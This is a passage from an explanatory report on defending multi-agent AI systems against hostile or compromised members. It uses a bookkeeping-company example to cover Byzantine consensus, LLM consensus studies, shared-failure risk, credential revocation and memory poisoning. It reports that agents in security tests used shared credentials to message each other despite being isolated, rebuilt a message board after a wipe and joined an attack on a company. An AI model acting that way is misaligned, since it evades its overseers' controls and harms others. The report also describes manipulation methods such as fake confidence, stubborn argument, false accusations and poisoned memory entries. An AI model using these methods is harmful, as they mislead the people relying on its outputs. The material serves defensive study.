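If B is the traitor, the commander is loyal and A must attack. A hears the same messages when the commander is the traitor, so he attacks then too. But by the same reasoning, B follows the commander's direct order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

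In general, coping with *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals. Suppose a method let six generals cope with two traitors. Three people could then use it by each playing two of the six generals. If one of the three were a traitor, at most two of the six would be, so the method would work. That would solve the problem for three generals and one traitor, which is impossible. The same argument rules out every group of 3*f* or fewer.

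Among four generals, the loyal ones can still agree if one is a traitor. The commander sends an order to each of three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two true versions each. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on his orders accurately, so they all have the same three versions and make the same choice.

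When there is more than one traitor, the lieutenants also have to report what others reported to them. With seven generals and two traitors, the original method takes three rounds and 156 messages to deliver one order.

The bookkeeping company may not need so many members. The bound applies when the members have to agree among themselves and a traitor can tell each of them something different. If a program the company trusts collects and counts all the answers, nobody can show it two versions of the same vote. Three honest agents can then outvote two hostile ones, as long as all three give the right answer. But the counting program is then a trusted source too, and an attacker who takes it over controls every decision.

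### What signatures change

The proof for three generals depends on B being able to lie about what the commander said. If the commander signs his orders and nobody can forge his signature, B can't produce a signed order to retreat unless the commander signed one. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, A and B show them to each other and both learn that he is the traitor. They then follow a rule they agreed on in advance, such as to retreat.

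Lamport and colleagues' method with signed messages works for any number of traitors. The loyal generals end up with the same set of signed orders because each one passes on what he receives. An attacker who steals a loyal general's key can sign as him, which means that general counts as a traitor.

Signatures show who said what, but a signed report can be false. If seven agents each sign a report of how much paper arrived, everyone can agree on what the seven reports were. The company still needs more honest reports than false ones to get the right figure from a vote.

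### Counting traitors without finding them

This approach suits sources that turn hostile because it ignores their past conduct. An attacker with two years of perfect service gets one vote, like everyone else, and the method works the first time the attacker lies. Nobody has to detect the change or decide who is responsible. The method only requires that no more than *f* members are hostile at once.

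The number of traitors the group is designed to tolerate is an assumption, and a clean record is little help in estimating it. The company also has to pay for the extra members on every decision, including the great majority in which nobody lies. Honest mistakes count toward the limit too. In a group of seven that can tolerate two traitors, one agent that misreads an invoice leaves room for only one attacker.

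Language models make this worse because two honest agents can answer the same question differently. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the classical methods assume members behave in deterministic, checkable ways. If computers run the same program on the same input, a different output shows that one of them has failed, but language models may disagree only because the question was hard.

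### Trimming extreme values

When the answer is a quantity, members can protect themselves by ignoring the most extreme values. Suppose five honest agents estimate the number of pallets in a warehouse at 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52, while two hostile ones report 5 and 500. The plain average is about 108. Dropping the two lowest and two highest figures leaves 49, 50 and 51, which average 50. If both hostile agents report 500 instead, the result rises only to 51.

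W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced) applies this idea to networks in which each member hears only from its neighbours. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes how each member repeatedly drops the *F* largest and *F* smallest values it receives, then moves to a weighted average of its own value and the rest. No member needs to know which neighbours are hostile. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), the non-hostile members settle on a value between the lowest and highest starting values if the network has the right shape and no member has more than *F* hostile neighbours.

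Agents in a network can have many connections and still never agree. For example, two teams of ten agents might start at different values, one at 4 and the other at 8, with each agent talking to its whole team and to one agent on the other team. If every agent drops the highest and lowest values it hears, it drops the only value from the other team, so the teams never agree. To prevent this, the network must be "(2*F* + 1)-robust", which means that for any two separate groups of members, at least one group includes a member who hears from 2*F* + 1 or more members outside it.

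Trimming doesn't work for Harrow Paper's account number, because averaging two account numbers produces a third one. It also doesn't protect against small lies, because a hostile agent that reports 52 pallets when there are 50 looks like an honest agent that miscounted.

### Resetting the members

The set of traitors can also change. An attacker might take over one agent in January and another in March, and stay hidden until they control enough agents to win a vote. The survey of threats to agents notes that the standard theory assumes a fixed number of traitors, while an attack on AI agents can spread from one to the next.

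A partial answer is to return every member to a clean state at regular intervals, whether or not anything seems wrong. In 2000 Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov described a system that does this. It can survive any number of takeovers of its members over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of them are faulty within any one short period.

Suppose that each of seven agents has a 1 per cent chance of being taken over in any month, independently of the others. Without resets, attackers have a 69 per cent chance of controlling more than two at once within five years. Resetting all seven every month reduces that chance to about 0.2 per cent.

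For an AI agent, a reset would mean reloading its software, instructions and access keys from a protected copy. This removes an intruder but also restores the flaw that let the intruder in, so the company has to repair that flaw. If the agent's old memories are restored too, they may include text that the attacker planted. Resets also don't help against a member whose owner was hostile from the start, and the company can't reset an accounting server that somebody else runs.

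### Groups that never decide

Tests on language models show that agents often can't agree even when all of them are honest. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random whole number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on any one of these numbers. In each round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop or after 50 rounds.

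The groups succeeded in only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs with no hostile agents. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Merely warning the agents that some members might be hostile cut Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

The researchers then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones. Success became much rarer, usually because the honest agents ran out of time and seldom because they stopped on a bad result.

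For a company paying an invoice, this is the better way to fail. But the hostile agents were told to prevent agreement, so the experiment doesn't show that agents are hard to steer towards a wrong answer. The voting rule also made agreement easy to prevent, because with eight honest agents and four hostile ones, the game couldn't end until every honest agent voted to stop.

Removing extreme proposals seems to solve much of this problem. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on a small Llama model. With two hostile agents, well within the one-third bound, the honest agents agreed in one run out of ten. When a program removed the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, the honest agents agreed in all ten. Removing six values from each end worked just as well with four, two or no hostile agents, so the program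 didn't need an exact count of them.

Even with no hostile agents, trimming raised the rate of agreement from 60 to 100 per cent, so part of its benefit comes from helping a weak model converge. The attackers were also easy to stop, because they pushed towards the ends of the scale and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who proposed values within the honest range could get past it.

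### Six traitors out of seven

One study seems to contradict the one-third bound. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of seven agents, six of them "malicious". The groups still answered 70 to 90 per cent of school arithmetic problems correctly, depending on which agents could communicate with each other.

The malicious agents were told to be helpful and solve the problem step by step, not to deceive anyone. They ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o mini. The researchers chose ten questions that weaker models often get wrong, but the average accuracy before any discussion implies that the six malicious agents were still right at least 57 per cent of the time.

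The more important difference is that an honest agent can solve an arithmetic problem itself and reject a wrong answer however many others repeat it, while in the generals' problem only the commander knows what order he gave. A lieutenant can't work out the order by reasoning, so he depends on what others tell him. The theorem also requires the loyal members to agree with each other, which is trivial when there is only one of them.

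The bound therefore still holds, but it doesn't apply to questions that each member can answer alone. In the bookkeeping company, every member can add up an invoice. But if only the purchasing agent can see the warehouse records, the other members can't determine on their own whether the paper arrived on 4 March. Not every member can determine Harrow Paper's account number alone, either.

Results were less consistent on questions about whether a request was safe to answer, where the right answer is harder to verify. The groups were right 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of the seven layouts and 10 to 30 per cent in the other four. The worst layout was a star with a weak agent at the centre, so all messages passed through that agent.

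Zheng and colleagues then built a system that gives more weight to confident agents. In one version the agents state their own confidence, and in another a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activations. The classifier version is closer to picking out the best agent than to holding a vote, since its groups chose the right answer to every question even though only one agent in seven had it at the start.

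### Judging answers instead of their authors

A real attacker would claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this against the confidence-weighted system in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, using one hostile agent that always reported 100 per cent confidence. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the agents were right about 61 per cent of the time before they talked. Afterwards, their accuracy fell to zero in two of the three network layouts.

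Lee and colleagues' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what agents claim about themselves. In each round, every agent:

1. sends its answer to its neighbours;
2. scores each answer it receives from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct;
3. drops up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own;
4. reconsiders its answer in light of the ones that remain.

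This method is a version of trimming in which agents discard answers that seem wrong instead of numbers that are too high or low. It has no leader or central counter for an attacker to take over. With seven agents and six rounds, it requires 91 calls to a language model for each question.

In a test with four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and three hostile ones, the group's majority answer was right on 93.3 per cent of problems from another mathematics competition, HMMT, compared with 10 per cent under the confidence-weighted system. But each of the four honest agents had solved every problem before the discussion began. A simple vote then would have been right every time, by four to three, so talking to the hostile agents did slight harm. Discussion was more useful in groups that included weaker honest agents. On one set of 500 problems, it raised the weaker agents' accuracy from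 42 to 55 per cent and the stronger ones' from 68 to 72 per cent.

The method works only as well as the agents can judge each other's answers. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and stay wrong. For a fact the agent cannot check, the score would be little more than a guess. For example, "The account ends in 4471" looks equally plausible whether the number belongs to the right account or a thief's.

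Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, designed DecentLLMs to work without a leader, because a series of hostile leaders can force a group to start over repeatedly. Several worker agents answer the question independently. Separate evaluator agents then score every answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts, and the system combines their scores with a geometric median. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores, and a few extreme scores can't move it far.

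On 100 difficult exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times, compared with 64 for a system whose leader needs two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one whose leader needs a simple majority. These differences result partly from Jo and Park's assumption that the leader-based systems would accept a middle-ranked answer. They didn't run those systems to check.

Jo and Park also added hostile evaluators for one question, who gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. With eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer when there were six hostile ones, but chose the bad answer when there were seven. The narrow honest majority wasn't enough, probably because the hostile evaluators gave identical scores while the honest ones disagreed. The bad answer was easy to recognise, since Jo and Park had created such answers by inserting advertisements and changing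 numbers.

### One stubborn agent

Hostile agents can also win by argument. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of six agents in which one was an attacker told to keep defending a wrong answer. The groups discussed common-sense questions or which software tool to use. The researchers included only questions that the group answered correctly without an attacker, and counted how often honest agents that began with the right answer had abandoned it after ten rounds.

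| The attacker's position | Honest agents that gave up the right answer |
|---|---|
| At the centre of a star | 65% |
| In a group where everyone talks to everyone | 33% |
| At the edge of a star | 24% |

These are averages over six models. The attacker did best at the centre because the other agents then received messages only from it. Many companies use this layout, in which one agent assigns tasks and collects the results.

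Abedini and colleagues explain the results with a model that sociologists developed for human groups. In each round, an agent's new opinion is

Each agent's new opinion is *γ* × its original opinion + (1 − *γ*) × [*α* × its current opinion + (1 − *α*) × the average of its neighbours' opinions].

The average gives more weight to neighbours that the agent trusts more. The constant *γ* measures how strongly an agent holds on to its original opinion, and *α* measures how slowly it moves from its current one. If the honest agents have a *γ* of zero and the attacker never changes its opinion, everyone eventually adopts the attacker's opinion, because each honest agent moves a little towards it in every round.

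An attacker has less influence when honest agents keep part of their original view. Suppose that half of each honest agent's final opinion comes from its own starting point and half from its neighbours, whom it trusts equally. In a group of six with one attacker, the attacker determines 58 per cent of the group's average opinion from the centre of a star network, 23 per cent from the edge of the star, and 31 per cent when everyone talks to everyone.

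Making agents more stubborn protects them but also makes it harder for them to learn from other agents that are right. Larger groups also helped, but less when the attacker was at the centre. Weighting agents by past accuracy failed against an attacker that behaved well at first. When the attacker answered ten warm-up questions correctly and the researchers then froze the trust scores, its success rate against GPT-5 mini was 83 per cent, compared with 19 per cent without trust scores. Continuing to check a random fifth of the questions reduced this to 35 per cent.

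In this experiment and in the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the honest agents had the right answer before they heard from the attacker. A company should therefore have its agents answer separately and record their answers before any discussion. If the discussion later changes the majority, a person should investigate why.

### Seven agents and one server

The arithmetic of voting usually assumes that members fail independently. Suppose that each of seven agents has a 5 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control. The group can cope with two traitors, and the chance of more than two is

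1 − 0.95⁷ − 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ − 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.4 per cent.

If all seven agents rely on the same tool or model, and the 5 per cent is the chance that an attacker controls it, then the attacker controls either all of them or none. The group therefore fails 5 per cent of the time, as often as a single agent would.

Even a small shared risk can account for most of the group's risk. If each agent still has a 5 per cent chance of failing, but one percentage point of that comes from a cause they share, the group's risk triples to about 1.2 per cent.

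Honest language models don't make mistakes independently. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer, which sometimes outvoted the right one.

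The effect of this on a group has a simple formula. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that if *ρ* is the average correlation between members' results, the variance of the group's average is 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if the members were independent. A group of *N* members is therefore worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

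independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.679 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.5. Between different models the correlation was 0.396, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2.

These figures describe accidental errors, and nobody seems to have measured how often attackers take over several agents together. Those takeovers could be even more correlated than the errors. A prompt injection that works on one copy of a model will probably work on other copies that read the same text, and a flaw in a shared library affects every agent that uses it. Using models from different companies would only partly help with both problems, because the agents may still share tools.

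In the bookkeeping example, seven different models that all get Harrow Paper's details from the accounting server will receive the same account number. If a thief has changed it, they will vote unanimously for the thief's number. Lamport and colleagues warned in 1982 that their method ensures only that all the computers use the same input, not that the input is correct, so a missile defence system, in their example, needs several radars as well as several computers.

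The company can check the account number against a source other than the accounting server, such as the last ten payments or a telephone call to a number it already had. One agent that checks three separate sources is better protected against a false account number than seven agents that all rely on the same one.

### Actions that need no vote

A vote protects only the actions that can't happen without it. If the bookkeeping agent holds the key to the payment tool, an attacker who controls that agent can send money without waiting for the other six to vote. To prevent this, the payment system itself has to require several approvals. With seven agents and at most two traitors, it could require five. Two traitors then couldn't make a payment by themselves or block one that all five honest agents approved.

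This makes sense for payments, deletions and changes to permissions, which are few and can wait, but it would be too slow for every search and email. An agent with an ordinary email tool can therefore still do harm alone. A vote among agents also would not have detected the blind copies that postmark-mcp added, because it added them after an agent had decided to send a message.

Voting also makes secrets harder to keep, because every member has to see the information it votes on. If seven agents vote on a decision that requires the company's payroll file, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control, there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one of them can leak the file.

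## Withdrawing access from a source that has turned

Suppose the bookkeeping company telephones Harrow Paper, learns that the account number was false and concludes that the accounting server has turned hostile. The server still has the access the company gave it, which might include a key for reading the company's bank statements. Revocation means withdrawing a permission or credential, so here it would mean cancelling that key.

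Revocation is easy to confuse with distrust, isolation and removal, but each leaves a different gap.

| Step | What the company does | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Thinks worse of the server, and perhaps checks its answers more often | The server keeps its key, and agents keep reading its replies |
| Isolation | Blocks new messages from the server | The server can still use its key |
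| Revocation | Cancels the key | Agents can still read the server's replies |
| Removal | Deletes the server's program or its entry in the agents' settings | Anyone with a copy of the key can still use it |

After its break-in, Mittwald switched off its MCP server and revoked the tokens. Removing the source alone can fail badly. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) recounts a July 2026 incident in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal security tests used credentials for a shared software repository to exchange messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. Halting the tests and wiping the repository didn't stop the messaging. Within two days, newly started agents had built another message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

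Removal can also destroy evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore describes four states for an agent's credentials: registered, active, suspended and retired. A company can retire an agent and still keep the records of what it did. Many of the paper's reasons for revoking access, such as a finished task or a change of model, involve no suspicion. A company that routinely revokes access in these cases will have less to revoke in an emergency.

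### Why cancelled permissions keep working

Revocation would take effect almost immediately if systems checked a central list of permissions before every action. To save time, the system that keeps the list usually issues tokens instead. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares a token to a cached copy of a permission. Changing the original permission doesn't change the copy, which keeps working until it expires or a system checks it against the list again.

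The number of unauthorised actions in the meantime depends on how the agent's software learns about the change. Parakhin simulated one agent that performed 100 operations per tick (a unit of simulated time) and revoked its permission at the start.

| Method | Calculation | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|
| The token expires after 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| The software checks the permission every 23 ticks | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
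| The issuer sends a notice, which takes 5 ticks to arrive | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| The token allows only 50 uses | at most 50 | 50 |

The calculation for periodic checks assumes a delay of one tick. With the five-tick delay used for the notice, it would give 2,800.

The simulation matched all four calculations exactly, which was guaranteed because the agent worked at a constant speed. The match confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how real systems behave. The use limit also adds overhead, because renewing a token takes an extra check. With 50 uses per token, 2 per cent of operations need this check, and with 10 uses, 10 per cent do.

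The use limit helps most when the agent is fast. In another simulation, ten agents each acted in about half of the ticks and passed permissions down a chain. A limit of 60 uses allowed 32.3 unauthorised operations on average, slightly more than the 29.9 when permissions expired after 120 ticks. Immediate notice allowed 14.9.

A limit on the number of actions also doesn't limit the damage each one does, and Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most harmful ones. Fifty payments of 8,000 dollars would cost the bookkeeping company 400,000 dollars. A token for payments should work only once, which requires a check before every payment. This is practical for a company that pays a few dozen invoices a day.

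Revocation can take effect quickly when every request passes through one gateway. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested this on Google Cloud with a decoy server that honest users had no reason to visit. When an attacker's program logged in to the decoy, an alarm made the gateway revoke that program's access. The gateway refused the program's next request within 303 milliseconds of the login, even though the program held a valid token. An honest program completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single measurement in a small laboratory system.

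### When two agents authorise the same helper

Agents can authorise other agents, so the company also has to decide who else loses access. Suppose its finance system, A, authorises the purchasing agent, B, and the bookkeeping agent, C. Both of them authorise D, an agent that searches documents:

```
A  -->  B  -->  D
A  -->  C  -->  D
```

If B turns hostile, the simplest response is to cancel B's permission and everything below it. But this would also stop D, even though the bookkeeping agent has done nothing wrong and still needs its searches.

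In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) propose cancelling a single delegation, in this case the one from A to B. An agent keeps its access as long as a chain of permissions still connects it to A. A program finds which agents lose access by listing those that A's permissions reach before the cancellation and removing those they still reach afterwards. Here, A's permissions reach B, C and D before the cancellation and C and D afterwards, so only B loses access.

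If B and C both turn hostile, the program has to consider the two cancellations together. Cancelling either one alone leaves D authorised through the other, so a program that worked out each cancellation separately and combined the results would stop B and C but leave D running without any valid permission. In tests on random networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of cases.

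The researchers also replayed cancellations on records of agents built with LangGraph, a popular framework. In all 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid permission, VERA kept it working, while cancelling everything below the revoked agent stopped it. That result follows from the definitions, and the 320 cases include many repeats. A more informative result is that 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input contained a shared agent, although the workflows were controlled and may not be typical.

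When agents belong to different companies, a company that traces permissions only through its own records can cancel too few. It can miss an agent at another company that depended on those permissions. Tracing permissions this way left at least one such agent authorised in all 880 cases where the cancellation should have crossed a company boundary.

VERA assumes that permission from either B or C is enough for D. If D needed approval from both, losing B's approval should stop it. Valid permission from C also doesn't make D safe, because D may already have acted on false information from B. Airlock, a system built by Zhan and colleagues, therefore records which agents read which outputs and, after an alarm, stops the work that bad data has reached.

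Airlock was tested in a simulated smart-home emergency, where a corrupted schedule had reached an assistant that controlled a lamp. Blocking only the source of the schedule still let through 13 bad lamp commands, as many as doing nothing. Blocking all commands to devices stopped these, but also stopped the 10 legitimate commands from an unrelated agent. Airlock stopped all 13 bad commands and let the 10 legitimate ones through. However, shutting down the faulty agent's whole team did equally well by this measure, so a small company may not need a system as elaborate as Airlock.

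### Actions already under way

Revoking a source's access may not stop something it has already started. Suppose the purchasing agent schedules a payment on Monday for Friday. On Tuesday the company cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and confirms that its program has exited. The bank accepted the order on Monday, and if it doesn't check the token again, it will still pay on Friday.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why none of the company's three observations proves that the work has ended.

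| Observation | What it shows | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| A system confirms the cancellation | It accepted or attempted the cancellation | Subtasks and queued messages |
| The agent's program exits | One program has stopped | Scheduled jobs and tasks on other machines |
| The issuer revokes the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Work accepted earlier, and other credentials obtained with the token |

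Both MCP and Agent2Agent treat cancellation as a request to stop, without guaranteeing that all the work behind it has stopped.

The researchers instead aim for what they call root-scoped quiescence. The "root" is an original grant of permission, and it is quiescent when nobody can use it to start another protected action. Work that depends on other grants can continue. Reaching this state takes four steps:

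1. Stop issuing permissions under the old grant.
2. Have every system that can carry out a protected action, such as the bank, refuse new requests that depend on the old grant.
3. Account for everything those systems accepted before they began refusing, and for every message still travelling between them.
4. Let shared work continue only after explicitly moving it to another valid grant.

Messages in transit matter because two systems can each correctly report having no work left while a message is travelling between them. A separate checker then reports that the grant is quiescent, something is still active, or the evidence is insufficient. Hearing nothing for a long time never counts as success.

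In the researchers' tests, a late action went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only stopped new permissions. It failed in both runs that also made the acting system refuse old requests. The tests involved no outside providers. If a bank offered no way to refuse such requests, the checker would have insufficient evidence.

Friday's payment might still go through even if the grant is quiescent. If the bank needs no further authorisation, the procedure records the payment as accepted on Monday and doesn't reverse it. The company would have to ask the bank to cancel the order.

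The controls in agent frameworks can fail in a similar way. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks. In all of them, an action could take effect after an operator had reason to think it had been stopped. In the five that can pause for approval before an action, one action could go ahead while another from the same step was waiting for approval. A person could therefore reject an action that had already happened. With real language models choosing the actions, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through, and it blocked all the failures measured in the tests.

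### Confirming that access has ended

A system can also receive a revocation order, confirm it and still let actions through. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
- C1: the issuer's system queues a notice.
- C2: a receiver acknowledges the notice.
- C3: the receiver checks and stores it.
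- C4: every gateway that handles the agent's tool calls starts refusing them.
- C5: no forbidden action takes effect during a stated period.

The researchers sent revocations to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, and cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored every revocation, but its gateways never received them. Of the 225 calls, 112 got through and changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions because the researchers had fixed in advance which calls went to which gateway. The experiment does not show how often such connections break.

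A further test used an agent that ran on GPT-4.1 mini and chose its own actions. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls in 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When a cut connection kept the revocation from reaching the gateways, the agent made 344 calls in another 20 runs. All of them got through, and 145 changed something. The agent completed its task in only 4 of all 60 runs, but it could still alter files and databases without permission.

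*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) points out that a compromised management service or database can also block a revocation and report to the user that it succeeded. The company should therefore check for itself that the revocation worked, for example by making a harmless request with the cancelled key, and check its bank account for further payments.

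Outsiders also need to know about the revocation. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but under common law a company that has presented the agent as authorised can still be bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith, unaware of the change. If the purchasing agent orders paper after losing its permissions, the company may have to pay Harrow Paper unless it has warned the supplier.

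### Getting an honest source removed

Attackers can exploit quick revocation by falsely accusing a reliable source. A thief who can't break into the accounting server might get the company to cut it off and then offer a replacement that returns the thief's account number. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a safeguard for agents that schedule machine maintenance, identifies a similar danger. An attacker who can't change the agent's decision may still trigger so many referrals to a human that the agent stops doing useful work.

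Language models can be too ready to act on accusations. In *Agents of Chaos*, the researcher who impersonated an agent's owner also told an agent that a named person had done something very serious. The agent agreed to ban the person and emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested a more ordinary case, in which a seller's product description contains a false claim about a competitor. Across 13 agents, one such claim changed the agent's choice in 50.7 per cent of decisions, though the rate for individual models ranged from zero to nearly 100 per cent. Deleting sentences in which one seller made claims about another reduced the rate to 10.3 per cent.

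*Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, a 2026 study of gossip among agents, offers more encouraging evidence. Two attackers praised each other and spread false criticism of the other agents. Agents running on most of the models compared the reports and largely discounted the criticism. But the attackers also refused to cooperate in every round, which made them easy to distrust. False criticism would be more convincing from a source with two years of good service.

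An honest agent can also set off an alarm by itself. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent had the correct key in its instructions but found a fake key planted as a trap, used it instead and lost its access. The agent ran on a small model, and a better one might not make this mistake. An attacker who knew about the trap could still try to steer honest agents towards it.

Wireless sensor networks face the same problem, since an enemy might capture a sensor and reprogram it. *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* (Moore, Clulow and colleagues, 2007) treats detecting misbehaviour, deciding whether to revoke a sensor and carrying out the revocation as separate steps. The sensors nearest a suspect usually have the best evidence of misbehaviour but often can't prove it to anyone else. For example, if one sensor accuses another of lying about its location and the other denies it, a base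 station can tell only that one of them is misbehaving.

Voting is an obvious solution, but it is slow, and attackers can manipulate it by voting together or creating fake members. The researchers propose two alternatives:

- Re-election: each member must regularly collect enough approvals from its neighbours, or its access lapses. A few liars can't remove an honest member that still has enough honest supporters.
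- Mutual removal: a member can remove another immediately, but only by giving up its own access as well. This makes false accusations expensive.

Mutual removal works only if new identities are hard to get. Otherwise, a thief would gladly register a new agent and give it up to remove the company's only accounting server.

An accusation from another agent should therefore start an investigation but never end a source's access permanently. Whoever makes the final decision should look for evidence that neither side controls, such as the telephone call to Harrow Paper.

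### Suspension, review and gradual limits

A person can judge this evidence better than an alarm can, but may take too long. An agent that performs ten operations a second can complete 6,000 during a ten-minute review. Automatic suspension is much faster but would often suspend honest sources. If the company permanently revoked access after every alarm from the earlier large-payment detector, it would cut off honest sources about 25 times for each theft it caught.

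Ghifiardi recommends narrow, reversible responses, such as the 15-minute suspension in his tests. Such responses limit the harm from a false alarm, but a thief can wait out a 15-minute suspension. For payments, the suspension should last until someone has reviewed the evidence. Meanwhile, the purchasing agent could keep its permission to read delivery records, unless the alarm suggests that it is leaking them.

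Under gradual reduction, a system withdraws permissions as evidence builds up. In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. Each anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, but each normal result raises it by only 1 per cent of the gap between it and 1. Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses permission to change anything after the second anomaly and loses all its permissions after the third.

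This treats honest mistakes fairly gently, and a perfect record can delay each penalty by at most one anomaly. But the agent loses no permissions after its first theft. Its score returns to 0.8 after 79 normal results, so it could steal once in every 80 actions indefinitely and keep its permission to make changes.

A company can reduce this risk by setting a higher standard for more dangerous permissions. In the system Nipu and colleagues propose, each permission has its own minimum score and can also require a minimum on a particular measure, such as factual reliability. The system recalculates permissions at every step, so an agent whose score falls could lose the ability to pay invoices but still be able to read them.

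Other agents also need to know when a source is restricted. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) defines separate labels for agents that have reduced permissions, are in quarantine, or are suspended for review. Because the protocol allows an agent to set its own label, other agents should rely only on labels set by the operator or an independent safeguard.

### Letting a source back in

The conditions for readmission should depend on why the company withdrew access. If the accusation was false, the source should get its access back promptly. *Cluster-Based Certificate Revocation with Vindication Capability for Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Liu, Nishiyama and colleagues) includes a procedure for clearing wrongly accused members, which many simpler schemes lack.

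If an outsider broke into an honest source, the source's owner should find and repair the flaw and replace every key the intruder could have copied. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a set of rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, gives faulty agents a limited time in quarantine without counting the fault as an offence. If the operator repairs the agent in that time, it can return to full participation. Otherwise it faces increasing penalties, from warnings and limits on its activity to a ban.

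No repair will help if the owner chose to steal. The company might still buy a harmless service from that owner, but it would be foolish to let them supply account numbers again.

Restoring a clean copy of an agent shouldn't restore its old permissions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, treat a restored version as a new agent, even if its code is identical to the old one. It needs a fresh grant, and any budget the agent had already spent stays spent. If the purchasing agent had used 60,000 dollars of a 100,000-dollar budget, restoring January's copy would not make that 60,000 dollars available again. An agent that depended on the revoked grant and was offline when it was revoked must also get new permission when it returns, from an authority that doesn't depend on the old grant.

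A readmitted source should start with low limits. The company should set these in software instead of leaving them to the agents' judgement, since the models in Chen's experiment differed widely in how far they trusted a partner that had failed. The company should also recheck everything the source wrote before it lost access, because changing every key won't remove a false account number already saved in the memory store.

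## Poisoned memories and document collections

An agent that searches the memory store next month can find one of the accounting server's false account numbers and pay the thief, even if the server no longer exists.

A memory store or document collection also has many authors. The company's store may hold notes by five agents, based on emails, web pages and the replies of a dozen tools, so the store's good overall record is weak evidence about any one entry. The store itself doesn't make calls or hold keys, and a false entry stays the same from the day one agent saves it to the day another relies on it, so there is no change in behaviour to detect.

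Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile text into an agent's memory so that it affects a later session. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which agents write to memory and six classes of attack that use them. *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests, found that many agents seem to trust whatever they retrieve from memory without checking it again.

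### From a web page to a payment

The bookkeeping agent's January note about Harrow Paper could have reached the store like this:

| Date | What happens | Text in the store | Recorded origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | The agent reads a web page that a thief has altered | "According to a web page, Harrow Paper has moved banks. New account ends in 4471. Not confirmed." | The page's address |
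| 31 January | A program merges the month's notes on each supplier | "Harrow Paper has moved banks. New account ends in 4471." | The bookkeeping agent |
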